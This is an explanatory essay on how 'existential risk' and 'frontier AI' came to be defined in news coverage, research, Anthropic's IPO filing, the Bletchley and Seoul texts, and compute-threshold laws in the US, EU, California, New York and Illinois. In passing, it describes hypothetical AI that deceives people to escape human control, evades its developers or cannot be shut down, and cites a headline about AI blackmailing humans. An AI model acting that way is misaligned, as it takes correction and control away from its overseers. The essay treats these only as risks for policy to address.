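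Workers and companies also use "existential" to describe threats to themselves. In July 2023, as Hollywood actors went on strike, their union SAG-AFTRA called AI "an existential threat to creative professions". The union was using an older sense of the word than Bostrom's. "Existential" has meant "concerning existence" for centuries, and politicians called dangers to particular countries existential threats long before AI risk was in the news. In this sense, something that could end a profession is an existential threat to it. Harris used the word the same way in her last question in London, when she asked whether a flood of AI disinformation was not "existential for democracy". A search of news archives for "existential" and "AI" would return both the union's complaint and Semafor's article.

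Specialists are not much more careful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that writers on both sides of the debate used "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" without making clear whether the words meant different things. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere and thinks the fear is overdone, switched between existential threats, doomsday scenarios and long-term risks. Yoshua Bengio, who shares the fear, appeared to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in a 2023 article. Swoboda and colleagues knew Ord's broader definition, but proposed that in discussions of AI "existential risk" should mainly mean extinction, since most people use it that way. This would make arguments clearer, but it would leave the AI-risk community without its usual term for a permanent dictatorship that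 relies on AI.

### What researchers found in the news

The largest recent study of how news outlets cover AI's dangers, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), did not count uses of the phrase "existential risk". It covers English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. From a list of 178,172 web addresses, the researchers could retrieve only 31,252 articles, from 115 news sites, because the others had vanished or were behind paywalls. They checked OpenAI's GPT-4o against 300 articles they had labelled by hand, then used it to select articles that described an effect of AI on people or society, which left 20,935. GPT-4o also sorted the harms in those articles by a scheme from the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

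Socioeconomic and environmental harms, such as lost jobs, ranked first. Outlets in Israel and India gave them a smaller share of their coverage than outlets in the other four countries. Among American outlets, those on the right wrote most about criminals and other malicious users, and those on the left about socioeconomic and environmental harms. MIT's scheme has no category for existential risk. An AI system that escaped human control would fall under safety failures, and a biological weapon made with AI's help would fall under malicious use, the same category as ordinary fraud. So the ranking doesn't show how often journalists wrote about the end of humanity, though it makes it unlikely that the subject dominated the news in those years. The missing articles may matter too, since politicians read some of the newspapers that have paywalls.

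Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, studied arguments more than harms. They used software to group millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 by topic, and interviewed 57 people who worked in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. One of the three debates they found in this material was whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. They also describe work by the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues, who had sorted coverage into four stories about AI: existential risk, faster progress as a good in itself, harm to society now, and a balance of risks. An older study that Anthis and colleagues cite gives some reason to doubt that the AI-risk community put fear of AI into the papers. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz examined thirty years of *New York Times* coverage and in 2017, more than five years before the extinction statement,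 reported growing concern about losing control of AI.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Others agree with Sharkey that talk of remote dangers distracts from present ones. A 2023 *Nature* editorial argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race one another and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate on regulation. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, called the talk a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. David Thorstad, a philosopher, said politicians can hide behind it when they have failed to deal with present problems.

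Swoboda and colleagues split the charge into testable claims. Funding for generative AI did surge, nearly octupling from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that fear of extinction had caused this. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT both attracted investors and frightened people. Even if the fear had brought in money, some of it might pay for work on present harms. They answered the complaint that executives dominate the debate by pointing out that academics, politicians and philanthropists had also signed the extinction statement. That reply is weak, because a list of signatures doesn't show whom ministers invited to meetings. Risto Uuk, one of the authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, so a sceptic might want evidence from elsewhere.

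Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from AI's present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in *PNAS* in 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a flattering analysis afterwards. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger. Others read headlines about its present effects, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Whatever they had read, participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

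This is good evidence against one version of the charge, that frightening the public about extinction makes it care less about discrimination or fraud. It doesn't settle Gebru and Thorstad's version, which concerns companies and politicians. Voters can easily worry about two problems at once, but a legislature with a crowded schedule may not have time to pass laws on both. Participants also read only a few headlines, while the critics are concerned with years of coverage. Blumenthal and Harris also cast doubt on the charge as it applies to politicians, since each used talk of humanity's survival to raise more immediate harms. But two politicians are too few to generalize from, and it is still unclear whether talk of extinction led officials to spend less time on biased software.

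### The words that lawmakers chose

Legislators mostly avoided the word "existential" when they wrote rules on the largest dangers of AI. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the biggest developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The legislature defined this as a foreseeable and material risk that one of the most powerful models will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition also requires that the model do one of a few listed things, such as give expert help with a biological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evade the control of its developer or user.

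A court can count 50 casualties but could never measure the lost potential of Earth-originating life. A law that applied only after an extinction would also be useless, because no court would be left to hear the case. The low threshold lets the state act on smaller disasters that might come first, but it also makes California's meaning of "catastrophic" very different from other common ones. The expert survey that NDTV reported set the bar for catastrophic harm at 20,000 times California's figure for casualties and 100 times its figure for damage.

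European officials preferred "loss of control", which describes how a disaster might happen, not how large it would be. The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to deal with "systemic risks". The Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply, names four: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It defines the last as the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which Bengio chaired, used the same phrase for hypothetical futures in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". That condition is close to the permanence in Bostrom's definition, which the European code doesn't require. The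 report noted that expert opinions on such a future range from implausible to likely.

The differences are easier to see with a few imagined cases.

| Case | Existential risk, as first defined | Extinction only | Catastrophic risk in SB 53 | Loss of control in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that nobody can shut down kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A dictator uses obedient AI to rule the world for ever, and nobody dies | Yes | No | No | No |
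| An unsupervised model destroys $2 billion of property in a cyberattack | No | No | Yes | Only if people couldn't reliably control it |
| A model escapes its developer for a month and does no damage | No | No | No | Yes |

The definitions in both rules leave out the concern of someone who worried mainly about the dictator. He might still argue that a government that can trace dangerous models would be better placed to stop a dictator from using one, and the California law does at least make companies report more about their models.

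AI companies use the same official language when they address governments. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, covers risks whose harm is "severe, difficult to reverse, and plausibly enabled" by frontier AI in the near term. "Difficult to reverse" faintly echoes Bostrom's "permanently". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* treats "loss-of-control" as a category that needs its own preparations, such as ways to detect systems acting outside their developers' control and to contain or shut them down. The company admits that this work is less developed than its plans for cyberattacks.

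### A warning to shareholders

The word "existential" appeared in an official filing in 2026, though a company wrote it. American companies that offer shares to the public must publish a prospectus, known as an S-1, that lists the risks to their business. Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's in September, and the final text became public on 26 October. In it Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026) writes in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that no company in modern history had gone so far in such a filing. By her count, the risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

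The warning about humanity takes up very little of that space. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* quoted the company as writing that concerns about such risks had been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers, regulators, policymakers, and industry participants". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi, a blogger who follows AI risk closely, objected that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and thought the company was playing down the danger. He has a point, because Hubinger had put a number on the danger in September, while a reader of the filing's sentence would learn only that some people were concerned.

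Journalists made the warning stronger. *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed that its technology "poses" existential risks, but the company had written "could". *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* (Hindustan Times) relayed a comment from Reuters that few companies, if any, had ever suggested their product could lead to human extinction. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gave the company's own words, but *Fortune* put "human extinction" in the page title. Anthropic's phrase can mean extinction, but it can also mean a permanent loss of control.

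The sentence also doesn't prove that the company believes the danger is large. Companies list risks partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding something, and lawyers tend to include whatever a judge might think an investor should have known. By October, after Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply, Anthropic could hardly have left the subject out. Still, the lawyers' caution means that a term from a philosophy paper had come to describe a risk that investors might complain of not being told about.

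Another passage that Nolan quotes suggests the lawyers thought more about disasters that people would survive than about extinction. Anthropic warned that after a catastrophic AI incident no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, would have "sufficient capacity" to cover the harm, which would matter only if someone were left alive to make a claim.

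## Frontier AI: from a policy paper to the Bletchley summit

Anthropic limited its proposed legislation on severe, hard-to-reverse harms to those from "frontier AI", a phrase that British officials had adopted only in 2023. Unlike "existential risk", which entered circulation with Bostrom's definition, "frontier AI" has no founding text. In 2023 a group of researchers, four companies and the British government all defined it, but their definitions did not all cover the same models.

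### A compliment for new technology

Engineers and scientists had used "frontier" as a compliment for decades. The *Oxford English Dictionary* explains the adjective as "pioneering, innovative". Brigitte Nerlich, who traced the phrase for Making Science Public, links this sense to the American myth of the frontier, from the Wild West to *Star Trek*. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research during the war, called science an "endless frontier".

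The early uses of "frontier AI" that Nerlich found, from 2018 and 2019, kept the friendly tone. *CIO Magazine* wrote in April 2018 that China was leading the way on "frontier AI research such as deep learning". In 2019, Chinese scholars of finance listed expert systems, which apply rules gathered from human specialists, among frontier AI technologies, although such programs were about half a century old. Chinese scholars of medicine asked for ethical guidelines on frontier AI the same year, so some of these writers did worry about harm, but they weren't using the phrase to mean a few unusually powerful or dangerous models.

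Staff at the AI companies may well have used the phrase in the years that followed. In May 2023 a team led by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind published a paper on testing models for extreme risks, which focused on models "at the frontier". *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* (2023), a post on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, gave the paper as an example of the new usage.

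### A definition by danger

On 6 July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues introduced "what we term 'frontier AI' models" in *Frontier AI Regulation*, meaning highly capable foundation models that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". A foundation model is trained on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks. Their examples of dangers included a model that lets a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, and one that escapes human control by deceiving people.

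The word "could" matters in this definition because the researchers wanted developers to assess a model's risks before releasing it, so the rules had to apply before anyone knew whether the model was dangerous. They thought that no model then in use had reached the level they feared, but that regulators should assume the next generation might. They left out narrow systems, even dangerous ones. Their example was a drug-discovery program that other researchers had directed to find the most toxic molecules it could. It found more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues thought that more targeted rules would suit such programs better.

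The paper defined "frontier AI" partly by danger, so a regulator would have to judge how dangerous a model might be to decide whether the rules covered it. The group acknowledged that nobody had a reliable way to do that in advance. The paper records that some of its 24 authors wanted to define frontier development instead as the attempt to build new and broad capabilities, for example by training a model with more computation than any system already in use. The group also considered a fixed threshold of training computation, the approach that several legislatures later took, but found none of these options fully satisfying.

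Less than three weeks later, on 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body. Their joint announcement, published by OpenAI as *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), promised safe and responsible development. Without mentioning danger, it defined frontier models as large models that can perform many tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models".

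Taken literally, that definition would have kept every company out of the forum. The forum admitted only organisations that "develop and deploy frontier models", but once a model is deployed, it is an existing model and can't exceed the most advanced existing models. The companies presumably meant the best models of the day and their successors, but the literal wording excluded every product they were then selling. That July, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, called "frontier model" "an undefinable moving-target term that excludes the existing models from governance". His complaint also applies to the definition by danger, since Anderljung and colleagues thought no model then in use met it.

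### The taskforce changes its name

In early 2023 the British government was using the term "foundation models" rather than "frontier AI". In April it set aside £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* set out plans to build national capability, use foundation models in public services and find opportunities across the economy, with AI safety as one aim among several. By the time the technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair that summer, safety research was the taskforce's leading aim, according to the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth had already warned the public in a newspaper article about what he called "God-like AI".

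On 7 September Hogarth published a progress report under the taskforce's new name. In it the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) warned that AI approaching human ability at writing software could increase cyberattacks, and that AI able to model biology might increase biological threats. Hogarth gave these "potentially significant frontier risks" as the reason for the new name. He used "frontier" to mean the most advanced stage of AI, writing that his team would evaluate "risk at the frontier of AI". UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023) quoted the government's announcement that day, which instead defined frontier AI by its danger, in GovAI's wording. Together, the two documents described the taskforce as studying both the most advanced models and models that might threaten global security, but did not make clear whether these were the same models.

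The wording could have reached officials through the taskforce's partners and advisers. The partners included the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests models for catastrophic risks. Bengio and Christiano sat on the advisory board with the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the deputy national security adviser. Divya Siddarth, one of the July paper's 24 authors, was due to join on secondment from her own non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project. She was to help develop tests of the models' social effects, so there is no reason to think she supplied the definition. But the people who wrote about frontier AI and the people who hired for the taskforce clearly knew one another.

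The government defined frontier AI by its dangers for less than three weeks. On 25 September it published *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the international summit it was planning for Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers had worked in the Second World War. Officials now defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform many tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". They wrote that this built on definitions from "various civil society and corporate actors", which they did not name.

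The phrase "a wide variety of tasks" also appears in the companies' July definition, as does most of the phrase about capabilities present in the most advanced models. Shared wording was the evidence linking the taskforce's first definition to GovAI, and here it suggests that the government had moved from a think tank's definition to one much closer to industry's. Officials made one important change, replacing the companies' "exceed" with "match or exceed", which brought existing products back under the definition. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* named the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, as frontier AI.

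The new definition did not settle what "frontier AI" meant, even inside government. On 25 October the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, published *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). The paper adopted "the government's chosen definition", then listed better memory, planning, accuracy and autonomy as things future systems would need to "fully meet" it. But the definition set the bar at the best models of October 2023, so those models already met it. The paper seems to use "frontier AI" for something more powerful than anything that existed, which may be what "frontier" suggests to most people.

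### Bletchley and Seoul

At the summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Its definition of frontier AI kept the comparison with "today's most advanced models" but added "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". It therefore covers, because of the danger, a kind of program that Anderljung and colleagues had deliberately left out. The definition also requires these narrow programs to match or exceed the most advanced models, and it isn't clear how anyone would compare a program that finds poisons with a chatbot.

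The declaration treats danger as the reason to care about frontier AI, no longer as the main test for defining it. The countries worried about deliberate misuse and about problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the summit's second day, the government turned the Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The word "frontier" had been in the body's name for exactly eight weeks.

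The term lasted longer in company pledges. On 21 May 2024, as a second summit opened in Seoul, leading AI companies made voluntary pledges to identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models, and others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text, which is also in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reuses the British definition with two changes. It covers systems, the products that companies build around models, as well as models, and it drops the word "today's".

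The Seoul promises covered models based on how they compared with other models. This was practical because nobody had to prove that a model was dangerous before the promises applied to it, and the companies would then assess the danger of each covered model. Anderljung and colleagues had worried about having to assess danger first to decide which models to cover. But a company whose model trails the leaders has promised nothing about that model, however dangerous it is.

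### Most capable or most dangerous

Two examples show how the definitions differ. The first is GPT-4, which was among the most capable models in the world in 2023. The second is a hypothetical model that a company releases some years later, well behind the leading models of its day but good enough to help a novice make a biological weapon.

| Definition | What makes a model "frontier" | GPT-4 in 2023 | The later, weaker but dangerous model |
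|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | It could threaten public safety severely | No, in the authors' judgement | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | It exceeds the most advanced existing models | No, if read literally | No |
| UK taskforce, 7 September 2023 | It could threaten public safety and global security severely | Probably not | Yes |
| UK summit introduction, 25 September 2023 | It matches or exceeds "today's" most advanced models | Yes | No, if "today" moves forward |
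| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | The same, plus some harmful narrow AI | Yes | No, if "today" moves forward |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | It matches or exceeds the most advanced models | Yes | No |

The word "today's" is ambiguous. If it refers to the day officials published the definition, every later model as good as GPT-4 counts as frontier AI, and the definition covers more models each year. If it refers to the day someone applies the definition, GPT-4 stopped counting once better models replaced it. The officials probably meant a moving frontier, because they also promised to identify where it was and where it might advance to. The Seoul commitments dropped "today's", which made that reading more natural.

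A definition based on danger can also change which models it covers. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that a model might stop counting as frontier AI if society's defences improved, for example if hospitals could quickly make a vaccine against any new virus. But a model can't stop counting merely because a rival has built a better one. This matters to anyone worried about models that the public can download. Government scientists wrote before the summit that these open models would almost certainly improve behind the frontier. If a certain level of ability is enough to help a terrorist, an open model will eventually reach it, and by then the companies at the frontier may be far ahead.

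The British government diluted the July paper's meaning of "frontier AI" by dropping the danger that Anderljung and colleagues had wanted the phrase to convey. This returned the word "frontier" to something like its earlier, ordinary sense of wherever the most advanced work is.

### Choosing words for officials

The EA Forum post in which Shevlane's paper appears is unusually direct evidence of how people in the AI-risk community chose their words. The post dates from 2023, after the companies had founded their forum but before the taskforce was renamed. It was meant to help people who speak to non-specialists, particularly about government policy, find terms that describe the right systems without "unnecessarily negative connotations".

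The author thought "frontier" had a good reputation in Washington, at least among Democrats. John F. Kennedy had called his programme the New Frontier, and a recent science funding bill in Congress was called the Endless Frontier Act. The word suggested discovery and innovation, though one person consulted for the post associated it with American expansion and colonialism. Its main drawback was that industry had settled on it, so people who used it might seem more sympathetic to the companies than they were.

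"AGI" put many people off because it sounded like science fiction, and some in AI ethics considered it marketing hype. The author also worried that talking about AGI might encourage more people to try to build it. "General-purpose AI" sounded less speculative, covered GPT-4 as well as future systems, and did not remind listeners of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. "Superintelligence", which the US government chose three years later as the name for all AI, immediately reminded listeners of Bostrom. The author expected it to sound weird to many people and do worse with non-specialists than most alternatives.

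The advice shows that at least some people who feared an AI catastrophe were willing to avoid their own vocabulary when talking to officials. It doesn't show that they invented "frontier AI" as a disguise, because the companies and the July paper were already using the phrase. It also shows that the community itself had not settled on defining the term by danger. The author used "frontier AI" for the most advanced models at a given moment, and noticed that Anderljung and colleagues meant something else. So did two of the three governance specialists whose comments the author reproduced. One of them had a separate term, "high-risk systems", for models sorted by danger. When British officials switched to a definition by comparison, they therefore adopted a meaning that many of the community's own policy specialists already preferred.

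### Did industry set the agenda?

Stilgoe claimed that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI", and complained in October 2023 that the government had let the AI industry set the summit's agenda. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* also reported that OpenAI had coined the term, in a white paper of 6 July, and that the founders of the Frontier Model Forum then adopted it.

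Stilgoe was partly right, because OpenAI's staff helped to write the first prominent definition of frontier AI as dangerous AI. That definition appeared in the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which OpenAI also published on its own website. The lead author worked at GovAI, and four of the 24 authors gave OpenAI as an affiliation, while a fifth had worked on the paper as a contractor for the company. But a note on contributions credits only three people with a significant role that included writing, and two of them, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, worked at OpenAI. OpenAI did not coin the phrase, which *CIO Magazine* had printed five years earlier, and the founders of the forum did not adopt the paper's definition.

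The complaint about the agenda matters more. Infosecurity Magazine reported that several critics saw the concept of frontier AI as a way for the companies to postpone regulation and keep their current products out of it. The summit partly supports their view. On 2 November ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, met the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, and they agreed to work on testing "the next generation" of models (UK government, 2023). The taskforce also depended on the companies for access to the models it was supposed to evaluate, and the summit's definition of frontier AI was close to the industry's own.

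On the other hand, the summit concentrated on misuse, such as help with biological attacks, and on loss of control. FHI and related groups had worried about both for years before most of these companies had a product to protect. The taskforce's first advisory board included intelligence officials, researchers and a family doctor, but no serving executive of a leading AI company. Government scientists had also warned in print that companies' commercial incentives were "highly likely" to influence what their executives said. It seems more likely that the AI-risk community and the security services supplied the agenda, and that the companies found it easy to accept. The evidence doesn't rule out a larger role for the companies, partly because people often moved between them and the community.

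In defence of the summit, UKTN's guest article *The AI Safety Summit was a success* (2023) argued that people should take the warnings of Altman and Hinton at their word and not assume that they mainly wanted to shape regulation. This argument is stronger for Hinton, who had left Google, than for Altman, who ran one of the AI companies. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argued that frontier AI's unusual features made it reasonable for the government to hold a summit on it, but that this was no reason to neglect older kinds of AI. Discussion at Bletchley was also somewhat broader than the official agenda. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the American policy institute CSIS, lists the effects of AI as it spreads through society among the four main subjects, alongside misuse, unexpected capabilities and "rogue AI".

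The government answered that it had room for only about 100 participants and that other bodies were already dealing with misinformation, bias and lost jobs. It cited work at the OECD and the Council of Europe, and its own white paper on AI regulation. It also held workshops before the summit with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, a trade association. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle, replied that the white paper "makes no regulatory changes". If she was right, the white paper gave no new legal protection to a British job applicant rejected by biased software.

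## How laws define a frontier model

The Bletchley Declaration placed no legal duties on anyone, so the governments that agreed to it didn't have to specify how to tell whether a model matched "today's most advanced" ones. A legislature that means to fine companies for breaking its rules needs a clear test. Between 2023 and 2026, the White House, the European Union and three American states each adopted a numerical threshold.

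### Why lawmakers count arithmetic

If a statute defined its scope only as "the most capable models now", a company starting a long training run in January couldn't tell whether the statute would cover the result, because that would depend on what its rivals released in the meantime. People also disagree about which of two models is better, since one may write better software and the other may answer medical questions better. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, says the likely results are that some companies would follow rules that didn't apply to them, others would break rules without meaning to, and there would be more lawsuits over who was covered.

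Lawmakers chose to define frontier models by training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The American threshold is 10²⁶ FLOPs, or a hundred million billion billion operations. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and developers can estimate how much they will use before training starts. Officials can also check compute more easily than a claim about what a model can do.

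But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for danger. The same paper warns that a legal test built on two proxies can easily stop serving its purpose, especially once companies have a reason to stay under the threshold.

### The texts in order

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" in two ways. The first definition covered models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", such as helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, or evading human control through deception. Anderljung and colleagues had used very similar examples that July. But the order used the second definition to decide which companies had to report to the government. Until the Department of Commerce wrote its own test, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than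 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

The best models of the time had used 5 × 10²⁵ operations or fewer, according to *Legal Considerations*, so the general threshold was aimed at the next generation, which Anderljung and colleagues had worried about. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A month later, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3, the first model to pass 10²⁶ operations, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

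European legislators avoided the word "frontier" in their AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. The Act instead has a class called the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", which includes any general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities". According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's website, these are capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This is very close to the British definition of frontier AI from September 2023. The drafters may have known the British text, or both may have borrowed from the companies' version.

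The Act then presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. A company can contest this by showing that its model's capabilities don't present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on factors such as its test performance and number of users. So in Europe other evidence can override the compute figure in either direction, whereas under Biden's order the figure decided whether a general-purpose model was covered.

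Governor Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024. He then convened a group of experts, and SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, follows their recommendations. SB 53 uses the term "frontier model", which Biden's order and the EU had avoided. It defines one as a foundation model whose training took "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

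SB 53 puts most of its duties on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Such a company must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. A smaller developer of a frontier model must report serious safety incidents and publish basic facts such as the languages the model supports, but it does not have to disclose whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

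New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes that the legislature passed the following March, according to Pozza, Scott and White, lawyers at the firm Wiley. The original test required both 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops the cost test and repeats California's definition almost word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

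Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which has the same threshold and revenue test. It adds an annual outside audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two states. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the company and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the company from tying the auditor's payment to the result.

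Congress had not enacted a definition when Maldonado wrote, after Illinois had acted. She reports that the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, uses California's language. If it passed in that form, a figure from a revoked presidential order would become the national standard.

| Text | Term | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
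| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 (revoked) | Dual-use foundation model | Over 10²⁶ (over 10²³ for mainly biological data) | None | Report to the federal government |
| EU AI Act, in force August 2024 | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Presumed over 10²⁵ | None | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | Frontier model | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million for the fullest duties | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents within 15 days |
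| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Frontier model | Over 10²⁶ | Same | Same, but report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | Frontier model | Over 10²⁶ | Same | As in New York, plus an annual outside audit from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act (House draft) | Frontier model | Over 10²⁶ | Follows California's language | None unless Congress passes it |

### What happens to a fixed line

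Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and about 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. A model with the same abilities would then be far below the American threshold but about 11% above the European one. Roughly five weeks later, it would fall below the European threshold too.

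The Commission could still try to put such a model in the systemic-risk class, but the wording would make this difficult, because by then the model would probably no longer match the most advanced ones. Any abilities that were dangerous at the start would be just as dangerous two years later, and many more companies could afford to reproduce them.

Spending on training is rising, so more models cross the threshold each year. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the American think tank Third Way, cites counts by the research group Epoch AI. By June 2025, at least 30 models had passed 10²⁵, but only a handful had passed 10²⁶. Epoch projects that 239 will have passed 10²⁶ by 2030, and many of those will be ordinary products. The same threshold can miss an efficient model with worrying abilities and cover an inefficient one with none.

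### Fine-tuning and distillation

After the first training run, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on narrower material, and often use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. All three state laws count the computing used in this later work toward the total. If a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations in the main run and 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, its total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and it has trained a frontier model, though neither stage alone would have reached the threshold.

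The state laws are less clear about a company that modifies another company's model. California's definition of a frontier model counts the original training run, but its definition of a frontier developer depends on how much compute "the person" has used or intends to use. A small firm that downloads a frontier model and spends little on adapting it is therefore probably not a frontier developer. It is harder to say how the law would apply if a second company had done the reinforcement learning in the example above, because the model would exceed the threshold but neither company would have used 10²⁶ operations itself.

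In the EU, a company that modifies another's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this should happen only in exceptional cases. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the second company would have to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says the company would then take on all the systemic-risk duties, because the original model is classed as having systemic risk. This threshold suits people who adapt a model for customer service, but someone could remove a model's safety training with a tiny fraction of that compute.

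Distillation is a bigger gap. A developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's original bill expressly covered distilled models, but Maldonado notes that the 2026 amendments removed that provision. The new definition doesn't mention distillation, so probably only the compute used to train the student counts. The EU's estimate of training compute also includes the generation of synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (2025). That would cover the compute used to produce the teacher's answers, which is usually far less than the compute used to train the teacher.

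Maldonado raises a related problem with reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. They use much of their compute to answer questions, and training thresholds don't count that compute.

### Proposed repairs

Maldonado and Sexton both want definitions based on what a model can do. California came close in May 2024, when its Senate passed a version of SB 1047 with a second way for a model to be covered. The bill would have included any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations "in 2024". It would still have covered the efficient model in the worked example. But no model on the market in 2024 had used that much compute, so a developer would have had to compare its model with one that nobody could buy or test.

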